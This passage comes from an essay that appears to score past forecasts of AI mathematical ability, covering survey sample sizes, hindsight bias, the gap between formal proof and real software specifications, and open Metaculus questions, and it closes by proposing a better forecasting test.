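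These explanations overlap, and all of them were made in hindsight. Together, the second and fourth explain most of the record. People measured one approach carefully, and a different one overtook it. Forecasters can learn from this to ask what would happen if the current method stopped mattering, but they still won't know which new method to expect or when.

### A thin record

Much of the evidence comes from very few people. In the 2016 survey, 45 researchers answered the question about the Putnam and 31 answered the one about research. A 2019 follow-up, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), includes a small panel in which only one person answered the Putnam question in one of its two framings. That person gave even odds within five years and 90% within ten, which was an excellent forecast. Two people in the same group answered the question about proving theorems; one gave even odds within 3.5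 years and the other within 40. The tournament's "domain experts" may also be a small group. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, only nine of them answered the tournament's question on the date of advanced AI, compared with more than 30 superforecasters.

The bets that people remember are not a fair sample either. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended or transformed everything, and whether anyone would spend $10 trillion on training one model. Those questions would take decades to settle, so they used the olympiad, which had a date, as the test. Urban's bets are easy to score because he kept them on his slides, but nobody has a list of the researchers who privately expected a gold medal by 2020.

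Hindsight also affects the scoring. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15, even though he could see every published system. Someone marking the Putnam task today knows how impressive the later results were and will probably be generous about the extra time. Memories also fade, and when the bet settled, one reader wrote that he had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

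### Proofs about software

Much of the record should also apply to software verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. A kernel checks these proofs too, so a system can practise without people checking its work, and general coding agents already prove most of the tasks in some collections. AI also progressed quickly in contest programming, where test cases check the answers. A Metaculus question from September 2022, *AI wins IOI gold medal* (qumeric, 2022), asked when an AI would win gold at the programming olympiad for school students. It resolved to 3 February 2025, five months before the mathematical gold.

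All these tasks come with a specification, and most software has none. A simple example is the task in the 2016 survey of writing Python code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Levermore counted it as met by 2023. If the definition said only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and a kernel would accept the proof. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input solves the problem for a list of numbers. For a list of customers sorted by surname, someone must still decide whether two people called Smith keep their original order, and where names with accents go. Two departments of the same company may want different answers.

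Mathematicians have this problem in a milder form. When the agents in the combinatorics project defined the wrong map, the right one was in the book. An old payroll system may have no such book, only the program and the people who depend on its behavior, including its bugs. A model can't learn what those people want by practicing proofs, although it may help by asking good questions or pointing out that two requirements conflict.

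It therefore makes sense to forecast separately how soon machines can prove that an ordinary program meets a *given* specification and how soon most important software will have a specification that its users accept. The first question resembles those about olympiads and formal libraries, and the risk is predicting too late a date. The second depends on money, habits and agreement. Urban's January 2026 forecast for textbooks is the better guide to it, because that forecast looks too optimistic even though agents could already do the work.

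### Forecasts still running in 2026

In a copy from November 2025, the open-source olympiad question on Metaculus had a median forecast of 28 August 2026, with a range from July 2025 to March 2028. Half of the probability falls after the median, so if the question is still open after that date, this is only weak evidence against the forecast, at most one bit. A related question, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), concerns a prize for publicly shared models. In July 2025 its forecasts were 17% for 2025, 32% for 2026, 23.8% for 2027 and 35.8% for 2028 or later. These add up to 108.6%, so they need rescaling before anyone scores them.

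The 2016 survey reached its ten-year mark in June 2026. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had given both mathematical tasks a 5% chance of being achieved by then, which makes the Putnam result a surprise of 4.3 bits. The research task is much harder to score. AI systems have solved open problems, so 2059 already looks far too late a date for a 50% chance of success. But scoring the task would require deciding what "routinely" means, which journals are the top ones, and whether a person chose the theorem.

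Szegedy's decade ends in July 2029 or 2030, so his forecast can be compared directly with the survey's forecast for the research task. Linear interpolation between the survey's 5% for ten years and 20% for twenty gives about 11% by mid-2030. Szegedy clearly thought human-level mathematics was more likely than that, but he never gave a probability. Urban and Paulson did not give probabilities for the claims scored earlier either, so none of the three can receive a definite score in bits.

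A new forecast could avoid most of these problems. It might use 100 theorems drawn at random from papers that leading journals have accepted but not yet published and that have no preprint online. A system fixed in advance would get each statement with its definitions and have one day to prove it, and specialists would check the proofs. Forecasters would give a probability for each possible range of scores in 2028. They would separately predict how many theorems of the system's own choosing the same journals would accept, because the 2016 survey combined choosing theorems with proving them, which made a partial success impossible to score.
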